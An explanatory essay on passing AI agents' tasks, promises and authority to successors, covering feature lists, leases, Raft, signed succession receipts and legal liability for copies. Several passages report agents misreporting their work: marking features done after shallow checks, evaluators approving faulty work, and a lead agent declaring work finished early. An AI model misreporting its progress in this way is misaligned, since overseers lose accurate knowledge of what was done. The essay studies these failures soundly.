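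The second mistake is easy for a new session to make, because it can see from the code that a login page works but not that the user also asked for a search box. To prevent this, Young had the first session expand the user's request into a full list of features, which for the chat site had more than 200 entries. Each entry describes a feature, lists steps for testing it, and has a field called "passes" that starts as false. Every later session reads the list, picks the most important feature that still fails, and works only on that one.

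The first session also starts a progress file, a log of what each session has done. Each session ends by committing its changes to git with a description and adding a summary to the log. The next session reads the git history and the log to see what was done recently, and the feature list to see what remains. It then starts the application and runs a basic test before adding anything, in case the previous session left something broken.

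Sessions may change only the "passes" field, and only after careful testing. The prompt includes a strong warning against deleting or editing tests. Young's team also chose JSON, a strict data format, because the model was less likely to overwrite it than ordinary text. But these rules are only instructions, and the same agent writes a feature, tests it and changes its field. Without explicit prompting, Claude tended to mark features complete after quick checks that missed failures a user would have noticed. Young says tools for operating a browser improved this dramatically, but gives no figures. Even with those tools, Claude couldn't see the browser's own alert boxes, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs.

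A field still set to "false" is a simple record of an outstanding obligation. It doesn't say which session must do the work, so any session can pick it up, which suits a project done in shifts. But if the first session leaves a feature off the list, no later session will notice that it is missing. Deng and colleagues found the same weakness in their contracts.

### Who decides that a feature is done

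In a 2026 post on harness design, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic reports that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is obviously mediocre. Rajasekaran therefore had a second agent, the evaluator, judge the work by clicking through the running program as a user would. Before the first agent wrote any code, the two agents agreed in writing on what would count as done. They settled on 27 criteria for the level editor in a program for making video games.

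The evaluator needed a lot of tuning. Early versions found real faults and then approved the work anyway. After several rounds of changes to the evaluator's prompt, the agents produced a game maker whose games a person could play. In the version built by a single agent, the game characters didn't respond to any input. The better version cost over 20 times as much. This was one comparison on one request, and the multi-agent setup also included a planning agent, so the improvement can't be attributed to the evaluator alone.

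Carlini relied on tests to direct the agents. They worked on whatever would make the tests pass, so a test that accepted wrong code would have led them to solve the wrong problem. Near the end of the project, new features frequently broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to block commits that did this. An entry marked as passing can therefore be out of date by the time a successor reads it, because other agents may have changed the surrounding code. The successor can only find out by running the test again.

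Newer models have made some of these measures unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to wrap up its work early as it neared what it took to be its context limit, so Rajasekaran's team regularly started a fresh agent with a written handoff. The problem largely disappeared with Opus 4.5, and Rajasekaran dropped the resets. With Opus 4.6, the evaluator checked the work once at the end, and on easier tasks it was no longer worth its cost. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* says that Claude Code, its coding agent, now has built-in memory and other ways to carry context between sessions. Even with better memory, an agent still has to find out what fifteen other agents are working on now.

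### Claiming a task with a lock

Carlini's agents claimed tasks with lock files. Before starting a task, an agent wrote a text file named after it, such as parse_if_statement.txt, and pushed the file to a folder called current_tasks in the shared copy of the project. Git rejects a push from any copy that lacks the latest changes, so if two agents claimed the same task, the slower one had to fetch those changes first. It then found the other agent's file and picked a different task. When an agent finished, it merged in the others' work, pushed its own and removed its lock.

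One agent accidentally ran a command that killed its own loop. If it held a lock at the time, its lock file would have stayed in the folder, and later sessions would have avoided a task that no agent was working on. Carlini doesn't describe a rule for removing stale lock files.

Locks also help only when the work can be divided into separate tasks. When the agents began compiling the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the new compiler, so that different agents worked on different bugs.

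Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports worse trouble at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Cursor's agents had equal status and used one shared file to claim tasks and record their progress. An agent was supposed to lock this file before changing it. Some agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and others failed while holding it. Agents also tried to take a lock they already had, or changed the file without one. Twenty agents slowed down to the output of two or three. Lin's later account of the same research, *Towards self-driving codebases*, gives the figure as one to three and adds that more prompting didn't help.

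These figures give a rough idea of how long the agents held the lock. Only one agent can hold it at a time, so if each agent needs it for a fraction f of its working time, the team can do the work of at most 1/f agents. An output of two or three agents would mean that each agent held the lock for a third to a half of its working time, and an output of one would mean that each held it all the time. The true fractions were probably lower, since locks left behind by failed agents would also have slowed the team. Still, writing down a claim takes seconds, so some agents evidently kept the lock while they did other things.

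In Carlini's project, each lock covered one task, so a stale lock blocked only that task, and the other agents could work on something else. A stale lock on Cursor's shared file could hold up all twenty agents.

### A lease and an agent that comes back

Neither Carlini nor Lin describes a lock that expires on its own, which fits a wider pattern. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting state and found that researchers focus more on accumulating and retrieving that state than on recovering it or giving it up.

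A lease is the standard remedy for an abandoned lock. Suppose agent A claims the task of adding a search box at minute 0, on a 30-minute lease. At minute 10, its machine freezes, and A appears dead to every other agent. With an ordinary lock file, the task would stay closed until somebody deleted the file. With the lease, the task opens again at minute 30, and agent B claims it and starts work.

At minute 32, the frozen machine recovers. A continues from where it stopped, with nothing in its conversation to show that 22 minutes have passed. It finishes its edit and pushes it on top of whatever B has done.

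The lease alone does not prevent this. Having A check its lease before writing would not be enough either, because the machine could freeze between the check and the write. The system that receives the write has to recognise that it is late and refuse it.

Each new claim on a task gets a number one higher than the last, and every write includes the number of the claim it was made under. The repository (the shared copy of the project) rejects any write with a lower number than the latest claim. If agent A has claim 7 and agent B then takes claim 8, the repository rejects any later write A makes under claim 7.

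| Minute | Event | Latest claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A claims the task until minute 30 | 7 | A can write |
| 10 | A's machine freezes | 7 | Nobody works on the task, and nobody else can claim it |
| 30 | The lease lapses and B claims the task until minute 60 | 8 | B can write |
| 32 | A pushes its edit with number 7 | 8 | The repository refuses it |
| 50 | B pushes the finished search box with number 8 | 8 | The repository accepts it |

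The repository can reject A's edit at minute 32 only if it has claim 8's number by then. B has been working for two minutes and has probably pushed nothing, so if the repository got claim numbers only from the writes it received, its highest number would still be 7 and it would accept the edit. The repository must therefore check the record of claims at each write, or B must register its number with the repository before starting work.

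The agent's name can't replace the number. Suppose A restarts and claims the task again at minute 30 under its old name, while a delayed push from its first attempt is still on its way. The delayed push and the new attempt's writes all come from "A", so only the number distinguishes them. Zhao and Zhao's counter for transfers of an agent's authority uses the same idea.

Neither Git's own check nor optimistic concurrency control, which Cursor tried after locks, replaces the number. Under optimistic concurrency control, agents read the shared state freely, but a write fails if the state has changed since the agent last read it. Lin found this simpler and more robust than locking. Either check might well stop A's first attempt at minute 32. But A could then fetch the latest version, merge its edit and push again, as Carlini's agents routinely did. Fetching updates A's copy of the code but leaves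 its claim at number 7.

A claim number protects only the systems that check it. If the task included emailing a customer, an email that A sent at minute 32 would still go out. The work A did in its first ten minutes may also be lost, because under Young's routine a session saves its changes and writes its summary at the end, which A never reached. B can build only on what A had already pushed, so agents have good reason to save their work to a private branch as they go.

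### How long a lease should last

A lease can be shorter than the task if the holder keeps renewing it. Suppose the holder renews every r minutes, and each renewal resets the lease to L minutes. If the holder dies, the task stays closed to other agents for between L − r and L minutes. If the holder is still working but falls silent, it is certain to keep its claim as long as the silence is shorter than L − r. After a longer silence, it may lose the claim to another agent, which is a false takeover.

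In the next table's scenario, the holder last renewed its claim at minute 10, just before it stopped responding, and another agent is waiting for the task.

| Lease | Task reopens if the holder has died | Holder silent for 8 minutes | Holder silent for 22 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Minute 15 | Loses its claim | Loses its claim |
| 10 minutes | Minute 20 | Keeps its claim | Loses its claim |
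| 30 minutes | Minute 40 | Keeps its claim | Keeps its claim |

How long a lock should last depends on the harm done by taking over a task too early and by waiting too long. Carlini's project cost just under $20,000 for nearly 2,000 sessions, so a mistaken takeover that wasted a whole session would have cost about $10. Waiting does very little harm while there are plenty of other tasks to do, but much more if several agents need the result. A lock on a file that every agent uses, like Cursor's, should expire within seconds.

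The model itself is poorly suited to renewing task claims. Carlini found that Claude couldn't tell the time and would spend hours running tests. The harness can renew claims on a timer instead, but then a renewal shows only that a program is still running.

An agent can lose track of its task while it is still running. *Quine* (Ke, 2026) describes a system in which each agent is an ordinary operating-system process, and an agent whose context is full can restart with an empty one under the same process number. Its overall mission carries over, but unsaved notes are lost, as in any context reset. A harness that checks only whether the process holding a lock is alive would find that it is, even if the agent no longer has any record of its claim. An agent should therefore save its claims before such a restart. The harness could also stop renewing the lock after a long stretch with no new work,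 although this would sometimes take a task away from an agent that was stuck on something difficult.

### What an expired claim leaves behind

When A's lease lapsed at minute 30, the user still had no search box. An expired claim lets another agent take the task, but the obligation to do it remains. The feature list would still show the search box as failing, no matter who had claimed it or how often the claim had lapsed.

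A project needs separate records of who has claimed a task and whether the task is complete, and the end of a lease should change only the record of the claim. A system can easily fail to keep the two separate. For example, if a queue deletes each task when an agent takes it, and the agent stops before finishing, no record of the task remains. In Carlini's folder, a missing lock file shows only that nobody is working on a task at the moment. The task may be finished, abandoned or never started. The failing test shows that there is still work to do.

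Agents also don't have to take a task that has become free. When Lin's agents had equal status, they avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and they kept doing so after Cursor replaced the locks. In such a team, a hard task could stay open for weeks without any agent attempting it.

Cursor responded by making particular agents responsible for the whole project. An intermediate design gave one lead agent so many duties, from planning to merging code, that it began to say work was finished before it was, among other faults. In the final design described in Lin's later account, a planner owns the full scope of the user's instructions and writes no code. It can pass part of that scope to a subplanner. Workers take individual tasks and report what they did, any concerns, and any departures from the plan. The system ran for a week and peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour.

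If a worker fails under this arrangement, the planner is still responsible for the work, much as Singh's debtor stays answerable after delegating. But the planner isn't told whether anyone has picked up its tasks, and a failed worker sends no report. The planner would have to notice the missing work when it next examined the code. Leases could help if the system reported each expired claim to the planner that set the task.

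A promise between two agents needs separate handling. Suppose A had told a third agent, C, that the search box would be ready by minute 45. A is still the debtor after its lease lapses at minute 30. B finishes at minute 50, within its own lease but five minutes after a deadline it never knew about, while C waits. If A had attached its promise to the claim record, B could have seen it at minute 30 and either taken it over or warned C that the search box would be late.

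## Choosing a successor and proving what it took over

Agent B took over the search box because it was the next agent to claim the task, and no rule required it to know what A had promised. Some systems are stricter. Raft, a method for keeping several servers in agreement, prevents a server from taking charge if it is missing an agreed decision. Three proposals from 2026 instead control or certify the transfer of authority from one agent to the next. How well each of the four handles an outstanding promise depends on whether it shows that the obligation passed to the successor, that the successor can perform it, or that somebody has performed it.

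### An election that protects earlier decisions

*In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) describes Raft, an algorithm for keeping identical copies of a log on a group of servers. One server, the leader, adds each new entry and sends it to the rest. If the leader fails, another server can stand for election. Elections take place in numbered terms, and each server has one vote per term. To win, a candidate needs votes from a majority of the whole group, and servers that are down still count toward the group's size.

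A server never votes for a candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. The log whose last entry has the later term is more up to date. If the terms are equal, the longer log is more up to date.

Suppose the billing company keeps its agent's promises in a Raft log on five servers. Server 1 leads in term 3 and adds entry 7, the promise to send a corrected invoice by Friday. The entry reaches servers 2 and 3 before server 1 fails. Server 4 runs for leader in term 4 and loses, so server 2 runs in term 5.

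| Server | Last entry | Vote on server 4 | Vote on server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | None (down) | None (down) |
| 2 | 7 | No | Yes (itself) |
| 3 | 7 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 6 | Yes (itself) | Yes |
| 5 | 6 | Yes | Yes |

Server 4 gets two votes, one short of the three it needs. Server 2 gets four and becomes leader with the promise in its log. Only two servers lack entry 7, so a candidate without it needs at least one vote from a server that has it, and that server will refuse.

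A Raft leader treats an entry from an earlier term as safe only once a majority of servers also has a later entry from the leader's own term. Without this rule, an entry held by a majority could still be lost. Suppose entry 7, the promise, had reached only server 2 before server 1 failed. Server 5 could then win term 4 with votes from servers 3 and 4, write a different entry 7 in its own log, and fail. Server 1 comes back, wins term 5 and copies the promise to server 3, so three servers now have it. If server 1 fails again, server 5 can still win, because its last entry dates from term 4 and the promise from term 3. It would then overwrite the promise.

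Ongaro and Ousterhout call an entry "committed" once a majority has recorded it in this safe way. This means the group won't lose the entry. It doesn't refer to a promise, and the invoice the entry describes may never have gone out. If server 1 had emailed the invoice just before failing and hadn't recorded sending it, server 2 would have a record only of the promise.

The company's agent should also wait for confirmation from the log before it tells the customer anything. If it promises the invoice while only servers 1 and 2 have the entry, servers 3, 4 and 5 can elect a leader without that entry. Once the entry is confirmed, any new leader will have it, but Raft doesn't choose the agents that use the servers, so the model that reads the promise may have no invoicing tool.

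### What a Succession Receipt contains

A customer can't inspect the company's servers, so she can't verify the result of an election among them. *Succession Receipts* (Sabey, 2026) proposes a signed file that records one completed transfer of authority between two agents. The registry that governed the transfer issues the file, and anyone with the registry's public key can check it without access to the registry's systems.

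The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Sabey, of Continuity Laboratories, submitted it as an independent, informational document. The IETF's site marks individual drafts, such as Richardson's *In Memoriam* (2025), as not endorsed by the IETF and without formal standing in its standards process. Version 02 of the receipts draft dates from 21 July 2026 and expires on 22 January 2027, but Sabey can replace it before then.

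These are the main parts of a receipt, applied to the billing company's switch of models on Thursday:

| Part | What it records | In the billing example |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | The old agent's identifier and the authorities it lost | The old agent may no longer issue invoices |
| Successor | The new agent's identifier, the scope of its authority and its chain of accountability | The new agent may issue invoices |
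| Legitimacy | The identifier of the evaluation under which the registry approved the transfer | The company's approval of the new model |
| Obligations and commitments | Two lists of what the successor takes over | The promised invoice, if the registry knew about it |
| Evidence | Events copied from the registry's ledger | The proposal, approval, revocation, grant and completion |
| Proof | The issuer's signature | The registry's signature on all of the above |

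Suppose the customer hires an auditor, who gets the registry's public key from a source she trusts. She computes the receipt's hash, a short code that changes if any part of the receipt changes, and checks the signature against it. She then recomputes the hash of every event in the evidence and checks any signatures on them. Unsigned events don't invalidate the receipt, but a signature that fails the check does.

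Finally, she checks that every claim in the receipt has a matching event and that every inherited obligation in the events is on the receipt's lists. Suppose the old agent had three open promises, numbered 41, 42 and 43. If the events show the successor inheriting all three but the receipt lists only 41 and 43, the check fails.

But if the registry never recorded that the successor inherited promise 42, the events and the lists agree, and the receipt passes. Sabey acknowledges that a single receipt can't prove that no other events exist. A companion format exports the whole ledger, which the auditor could use to work out what the old agent owed on Thursday and notice that promise 42 was missing. She still wouldn't find a promise that the agent made in conversation and nobody recorded.

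The auditor also has to trust the issuer. An issuer that fabricates events, recomputes their hashes and signs everything again can produce a consistent receipt for a transfer that its ledger never recorded. Sabey proposes regularly storing fingerprints of the ledger with an outside service, so that a ledger rewritten later would not match them. Trust in the issuer matters for the billing promise because the company may be both the debtor and the issuer. The customer's own copy of the chat might be better evidence of what the company owes her.

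Even an honest receipt leaves much unproven. It gives the identifier of the legitimacy evaluation but doesn't show that the evaluation was sound. An optional field can link to a separate record that a named person approved the transfer beforehand, but an auditor without that record can check only the link's format. The draft has no field for the creditor's consent, or for whether the old debtor stays answerable, which Singh treats as a basic question about delegation. None of the checks compares the successor's authority with its obligations, so a receipt could pass even if the successor had inherited a promise to pay a refund but had no authority to pay it.

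A complete receipt might also show the customer what was promised to other people. *SD Succession Receipts* (Sabey, 2026) covers partial receipts that a reader can check against the same signature.

### Why identical files don't make a legitimate successor

In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) explain why a company can't recognise a legitimate successor just by checking that its code and settings exactly match an approved version. Somebody can install the same files twice, and both copies will match even though at most one of them should be able to act. Files restored after the company has revoked the agent's authority will also match.

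Zhu and Wang therefore give an identity to each generation, meaning one authorised launch of an agent. In simplified form, the identifier is

id = H(files, parent, ancestors, grant, n)

where H is a hash, the grant is the original source of authority, and n is a sequence number that the ledger issues once and never reuses. Restoring last month's files produces a generation with the same files but a new n, so it has a new identifier and needs a new approval. It can't use the approvals or authority of the generation that originally ran those files.

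A successor also doesn't get back what earlier generations used. In one of Zhu and Wang's tests, a generation had used 90 tokens of a 100-token grant before a successor replaced it. The successor could use the remaining 10, and the ledger rejected any use beyond that. If the grant had been tied to the files, restoring the original version would have made all 100 tokens available again.

To replace an agent, someone proposes a successor, and a certifier outside the proposer's control approves it. The ledger then reserves some or all of the predecessor's remaining authority for the successor. While the reservation lasts, the predecessor can't start new protected actions, such as payments, and the successor isn't active yet, so neither can do anything new. A single transaction then shuts out the predecessor and activates the successor, so the two are never active at once. (An agent with several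 successors has to divide its remaining authority among them.)

The old process may keep running, because the ledger cannot stop it. But every protected action must pass through a broker outside the agents, which checks the ledger each time. The broker rejects the old process, much as a repository rejects a write with an outdated claim number. Each request has an identifier that works like an idempotency key, so repeating a request that the broker accepted before the handoff only returns the original receipt.

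These rules keep a successor from getting too much authority, but they don't ensure that it has enough to keep its predecessor's promises. Suppose an agent with $40 left in its refund budget promises a customer $30, and the company replaces it with an agent that has a $20 budget. The transfer satisfies every rule, because the new budget doesn't exceed the old one. But the new agent can't pay the refund, and Zhu and Wang's ledger wouldn't reveal the problem because it has no entry for the promise.

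An interrupted handoff can also delay a promise. Zhu and Wang killed a process at 16 points during a handoff. The system returned to its pre-transfer state after 12 of these crashes and to its post-transfer state after the other 4, always with exactly one active agent. But in the 12 pre-transfer cases, the successor's reservation was still in place, and the prototype has no timer to end it. The recovered agent would be listed as active but unable to make new payments until someone resolved the handoff.

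Zhu and Wang prove their guarantees under ten assumptions. One is that every protected action goes through the broker. An agent that kept a password for a payment service outside the broker could keep making payments after it was replaced. The proofs also assume that nobody rewrites the ledger or leaves a descendant out of it, and that the records are authentic, but the prototype doesn't verify signatures or the identity of whoever calls it.

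Zhu and Wang tested the prototype on 32 cases whose correct verdicts they had fixed in advance, 14 to allow and 18 to deny. It got all 32 right through each of two interfaces. A rule requiring files identical to the predecessor's got only the 18 denials right, because it also rejected every legitimate successor. Zhu and Wang also tried one modified or descendant agent from each of two public projects, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine. Both times, the broker accepted the successor's action and rejected its predecessor's. These tests show that the prototype follows its rules in the chosen cases, but not how often real replacements would raise situations the tests didn't cover.

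### A current version and an outdated writer

*Beyond Memory* (He and Yu, 2026) applies a similar principle to an agent's stored state, such as its memories, plans and settings. Its Continuity Kernel recognises one version of the state as current. Drafts, backups and rejected versions may be kept in the same storage, but they have no authority.

A model or tool can only propose a change. The kernel rejects a proposal based on an outdated version, as in the optimistic concurrency control that Cursor tried. The kernel also checks permission against the rules in force before the change, so a proposal can't grant itself the permission it needs. He and Yu suggest that an ordinary database or a system such as Raft could carry out the final step.

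The writer is the process allowed to update the state. To replace it, an operator prepares the handoff, removes the old writer, and then activates the new one. Removing the old writer also advances a number called the epoch, so the kernel rejects any later change from that writer.

In Zhu and Wang's design, the old agent stays in place until the successor takes over, though the reservation blocks it from taking new actions. He and Yu's design removes the old writer first, leaving a deliberate gap with no writer. A crash during the gap can't leave two writers, but the gap can cause delays. In the purchase example, the customer paid at time 8 and the merchant had to ship before 13. If the merchant removes the old writer at 10, the chosen successor fails to start, and a second one becomes active at 14, the deadline passes with no writer. The merchant can't restore the old writer in the meantime,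 because after removal the kernel allows only activation or a change of target.

He and Yu recommend recording an external action as an intention and having a separate service carry it out. If the old agent had recorded the shipping order before time 10, the parcel could presumably still have left on time. If it had not, nobody could have recorded the order until after the deadline. He and Yu say they guarantee safety but not availability, and keeping a promise with a deadline requires both.

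The kernel handles backups more carefully than the merchant did in the earlier example, where restoring a backup from time 7 erased the payment made at 8. Restoration creates a new version on top of the current one. The operator chooses which parts take their old values, and everything else stays current:

new state = Restore(current state, old state, chosen parts)

Permissions, revocations, the writer and the epoch always stay current, so a backup can't bring back an old writer or its credentials. Outstanding commitments don't have this protection. If the merchant includes its order records among the parts it restores, the payment disappears from the current state again. The version that contained it remains in the history, where a successor could find it if it knew to look. A company that uses such a kernel should protect its commitments in the same way as its permissions.

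He and Yu also distinguish four levels of evidence that a receipt can provide. The lowest level shows that the receipt is well formed and has a valid signature. The second is a trusted kernel's attestation to the decision. The third allows someone to repeat the decision from the original inputs. The highest uses a certified copy of the log or the state to show that the decision took effect. This last level is necessary because a kernel may sign a receipt just before its database fails to save the change. Checking a Succession Receipt offline does not reach the highest level, which would require the outside fingerprints or something similar.

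He and Yu tested their rules on a simplified model by exploring every sequence of up to seven steps. They found no violation in 2,808,230 states. A complete handoff takes at least three steps, so the test covered at most two in a row. The model's nine assumptions include that the database saves each accepted change completely or not at all, that keys are protected, and that nothing can bypass the kernel. He and Yu don't claim to have tested a real database under crashes, and an accepted memory can still be false.

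### Checking that the successor can do the work

For the billing promise, each proposal would provide a different piece of evidence:

| Proposal | The promise passed to the successor | The successor can keep it | Somebody has kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raft | The new leader has the record, but the debtor doesn't change | No evidence | Only an entry that someone recorded the invoice as sent |
| Succession Receipts | The issuer recorded the transfer | The successor has some authority, which may not cover invoices | No evidence |
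| Zhu and Wang's ledger | No evidence, because only authority passes | The successor has permission and a budget | The broker accepted the action |
| Continuity Kernel | The record passes on if the state includes it | The successor may update the state | The state contains the intention to send the invoice |

The middle question gets the weakest answers, since a successor may have permission to send an invoice without being able to produce a correct one. In Zhu and Wang's general model, an operator can require several kinds of evidence, such as test results, before approving a successor and making it active. The operator could also require evidence that the successor has the tools, budget and time for every commitment on the predecessor's list.

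Tang and colleagues' feasibility test does something close to this for a single reply by comparing a promise with the agent's abilities. In the billing example, a certifier would run this test on the invoice promise before Thursday's switch and reject the new model if it had no invoicing tool. A trial run on a copy of the billing system, like the ones Deng and colleagues use to check plans, would be stronger evidence, because a model can have a tool and still use it badly.

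Zhu and Wang's prototype would store the certifier's approval and a hash of the evidence without evaluating the evidence, so it would treat a careless approval the same as a careful one. A refusal would help only if the old agent could still send the invoice. If the company was replacing that agent because its model was about to go offline, the certifier would have to find another successor before Friday or tell the customer that the invoice would be late.

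## Copies and new versions: who owes what the original promised

A certifier can check whether one chosen successor is able to send the invoice. But if the billing company had started three copies of its agent on Thursday, someone would first have had to decide which of them was responsible for sending it. A copy could count as a new business, as extra capacity for an old one, or as an heir, and its code doesn't determine which.

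### One copied planner under three sets of rules

In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney and Morstatter (2026) simulated all three arrangements. They started with 16 providers, each with a route-planning program, and copied each program exactly. Eight requesters posted 64 tasks and set aside the payment for each one in advance. The tasks had to share four compute slots, because copying a program doesn't copy the computer it runs on.

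In the first arrangement, each copy enters the market as an independent supplier. In the second, the original provider licenses the copied skill, and a temporary executor performs one task and disappears. In the third, the copy becomes a successor within a lineage, which consists of the original provider and its copies.

| | Independent supplier | Licensed capacity | Successor in a lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
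| Owner of the copied skill | The copy | The original provider | The copy |
| Who owes a task | The supplier that takes it | The temporary executor | The whole lineage, jointly |
| Who gets the payment | The supplier that performs it | The original provider | The member that performs it |
| Participants at the end | 40 | 24, plus 64 executors without accounts | 40, including 16 successors |

All three runs completed every task, with the same routes, verification results and completion times. This was expected, because Gurney and Morstatter used the same scenario and task allocation method in each run and varied mainly the participants' positions and rights. But it means an auditor can't tell who owed a route from a log of how the planner produced it, however detailed the log is.

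Under licensing, the executor owes the task but has no account to pay from, and the provider collects the payment. If the executor failed, the requester's claim would be against a program that had no money and was no longer running. The requester could presumably take back the payment it had set aside, but not recover any further loss. It would be better protected if the provider stayed answerable for the executor, as a debtor who delegates a commitment does according to Singh.

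### One duty for a whole lineage

A successor inherits the original's standing commitment but not its balance or later history. Each task bound to the lineage creates one duty that all members owe jointly. When one member does the work and it passes verification, the duty is discharged for everyone, but only that member is paid.

This suits a requester because they don't depend on any particular copy surviving. But the standing commitment resembles the general terms of a quote more than a promise to one customer. Gurney and Morstatter don't say what happens to a task that the original has accepted but not finished when the copy is made.

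They note that the simulation never tested failure. Every task succeeded, so no joint duty went unmet. Successors didn't inherit the balance, but this made no difference because the founders started with empty accounts. They also looked for a similar institution among service contracts, licensing, corporate succession and group commitments, but found only partial matches. There is therefore no obvious precedent for what should follow a failure.

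### Three copies and no route

Suppose a customer pays an agent $40 in advance to plan a delivery route by Friday. The company that owns the agent then replaces it with three copies, A, B and C, which inherit the duty but not the $40. Planning the route would cost a copy $5 in computing time and earn it nothing. None of the copies does it, and the customer loses $60, including the $40 payment. By then, A has earned $10 from other work, B has earned $50 and C has earned nothing.

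| Rule | Who had to produce the route | What the customer recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint liability, with the whole loss due from any copy | Any of the three | $60: $10 from A and $50 from B |
| Joint liability, in equal shares of $20 | Any of the three | $30: $10 from A and $20 from B |
| A is the named debtor | A | $10 |
| The original's owner is liable | The owner, using any copy | $60, if the owner can pay |

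The first rule protects the customer, but B loses everything it has earned even though it was no more at fault than C. A right to reclaim part of the money from C would be worthless.

Sharing a duty also gives each copy less reason to act. Suppose instead that every copy can afford a $20 share, cares only about its own balance and can't consult the others. Acting costs it $5. If each of the others stays idle with probability q, waiting costs it $20q² on average, because it pays only if both of them stay idle. The two costs are equal when q is one half. If all three copies stay idle with that probability, none of them acts one time in eight, and half the time at least two plan the same route. Exact copies could do worse, since identical programs with identical information may all make the same choice. A single named debtor facing the whole $60 loss would spend the $5.

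It seems best to name one copy to do the work and to decide separately who is liable if it fails. The simulation already assigns each task to one member, but it has no tested rule for what happens if that member stops. A lease would let another copy take over. That copy would also need enough authority for the job, which it might lack if the copies had to divide the original's authority.

Whether the other copies should share the liability depends on what they are trying to achieve. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whichever twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her, so the law has to treat the twins as separate. But if the twins are content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna could confess to everything and hand her assets to Betty, and only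 punishing both would deter them.

By the same reasoning, copies that pursue a common goal should answer for one another's promises. Otherwise they could make every promise in the name of C, which has no money, and keep their earnings with B. Copies that compete with one another are better treated as separate debtors. But a customer can't easily tell which kind she is dealing with. Arbel and colleagues note that two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

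Making the original's owner liable avoids that question. It also puts the loss on the party that decided to make the copies and, in this example, kept the $40. It works less well if the owner has sold a copy to another company, because the owner would be liable for an agent it couldn't direct.

### An upgraded model and its open contracts

An upgrade leaves only one agent, but it may not be clear whether it is the same one. Ruan's *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a planned blockchain platform on which AI agents would operate as businesses. When an agent's underlying model changes, the agent might keep its identifier, reputation score and active contracts, or it might count as a new entity that needs fresh certification. Ruan writes that this question "has no specified answer" in the platform's design.

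His proposed research would separate minor updates from major ones. A minor update, such as a parameter adjustment that leaves the agent's certified behaviour intact, would need only a shorter round of testing. A major change to the model's architecture would require full certification and a new identifier. Each active contract would then either end or pass to the new identifier by novation, which replaces one party to a contract with another. Every party would have to consent with a cryptographic signature.

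Novation lets the creditor decide whether to accept a new debtor, and a Succession Receipt doesn't record that decision. But some creditors won't reply when asked. If an operator upgrades an agent with 200 open contracts and ten customers don't reply, Ruan's stated alternative is to terminate those ten contracts, which would break any promise already due. The operator could avoid this by running the old version until it finished those ten jobs, provided the old model was still available.

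Using certification tests to separate minor updates from major ones also has a weakness, because an update could pass every test and still make the agent worse at the one thing it had promised. A model's provider may also change the model without telling anyone. Ruan suggests monitoring an agent's responses for signs of such a change and suspending the agent while it is tested again. But even a sensible suspension from Thursday until Monday would make the agent miss a Friday deadline.

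These are plans for future work in a paper that hasn't been peer reviewed, and Ruan belongs to the foundation behind the platform. Nobody has yet shown that the novation procedure works.

### A company that outlasts its agents

Arbel and colleagues compare an upgraded agent to the Ship of Theseus, whose crew replaces its planks one by one. An agent might begin as one version of Claude and gradually acquire new weights, instructions and conversation history. They argue that psychological continuity doesn't settle when it has become a different agent.

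Their solution is to make an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, the party to the contract. An A-corp would be a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Like an ordinary company, it would remain the same debtor when its agents changed, so an upgrade would not require a novation. If the A-corp had promised the delivery route, the customer wouldn't need to know how many copies it was running or whether any of them had existed when she paid.

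A digital key would show which acts belong to the A-corp. The A-corp's managing AI would hold the master key and issue limited tokens, such as one that lets a copy approve purchases of up to $100. The other party would check the copy's signature and limits against a public registry. Any act with a valid signature would bind the A-corp, which couldn't later claim that the copy had acted without permission.

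Without the certificate, however, the law would treat the A-corp as having done nothing. Under the proposal, A-corps would present their credentials in every interaction, so a signed billing chat might well bind the company. But if the agent's token covered only answering questions, a promise to send an invoice could fall outside it, and the customer would have to notice that before relying on the promise.

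Even a binding promise is worth only as much as the A-corp can pay. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so the owners would normally lose no more than their stake. Courts could hold them liable for more if they had left the A-corp with too little money, mixed its assets with their own or used it for fraud. An owner could also take the assets out as dividends and wind up the A-corp. While the A-corp exists, a new managing AI would still have to look up what its predecessors had signed.

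No country had such an entity when Arbel and colleagues proposed it. Their later post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), discusses a bill that Argentina's government sent to Congress on 29 May 2026. The bill would allow companies run entirely by AI agents and make those companies liable with their assets for harm the agents cause. They argue that a victim might be unable to find out which company to sue, because the bill has no registry, keys or disclosure of owners. The historian Yuval Noah Harari opposes the whole idea because, he says, corporate personhood would give AI wide access to financial and political systems. They reply that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration would at least make them traceable.

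### The case for the existing company as debtor

The billing customer is already dealing with an ordinary corporation, so she doesn't need a new kind. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that existing law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons. On that view, neither the old model nor the new one has ever legally owed the invoice, which leaves the company as the remaining candidate.

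The law of agency offers a way to attribute the promise to the company. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a principal can be bound if it gave an agent authority, expressly or by implication, or if its words or conduct led someone to rely reasonably on the agent's apparent authority. A company that puts an AI agent in its billing chat gives customers good reason to think the agent can promise an invoice. The company might still argue that the AI was never legally its agent or exceeded its authority, but replacing the model on Thursday would support neither argument. Gervais and Nay similarly say, according to the law firm Jones Walker, that the law can attribute an AI system's conduct to people or institutions without giving the system legal status.

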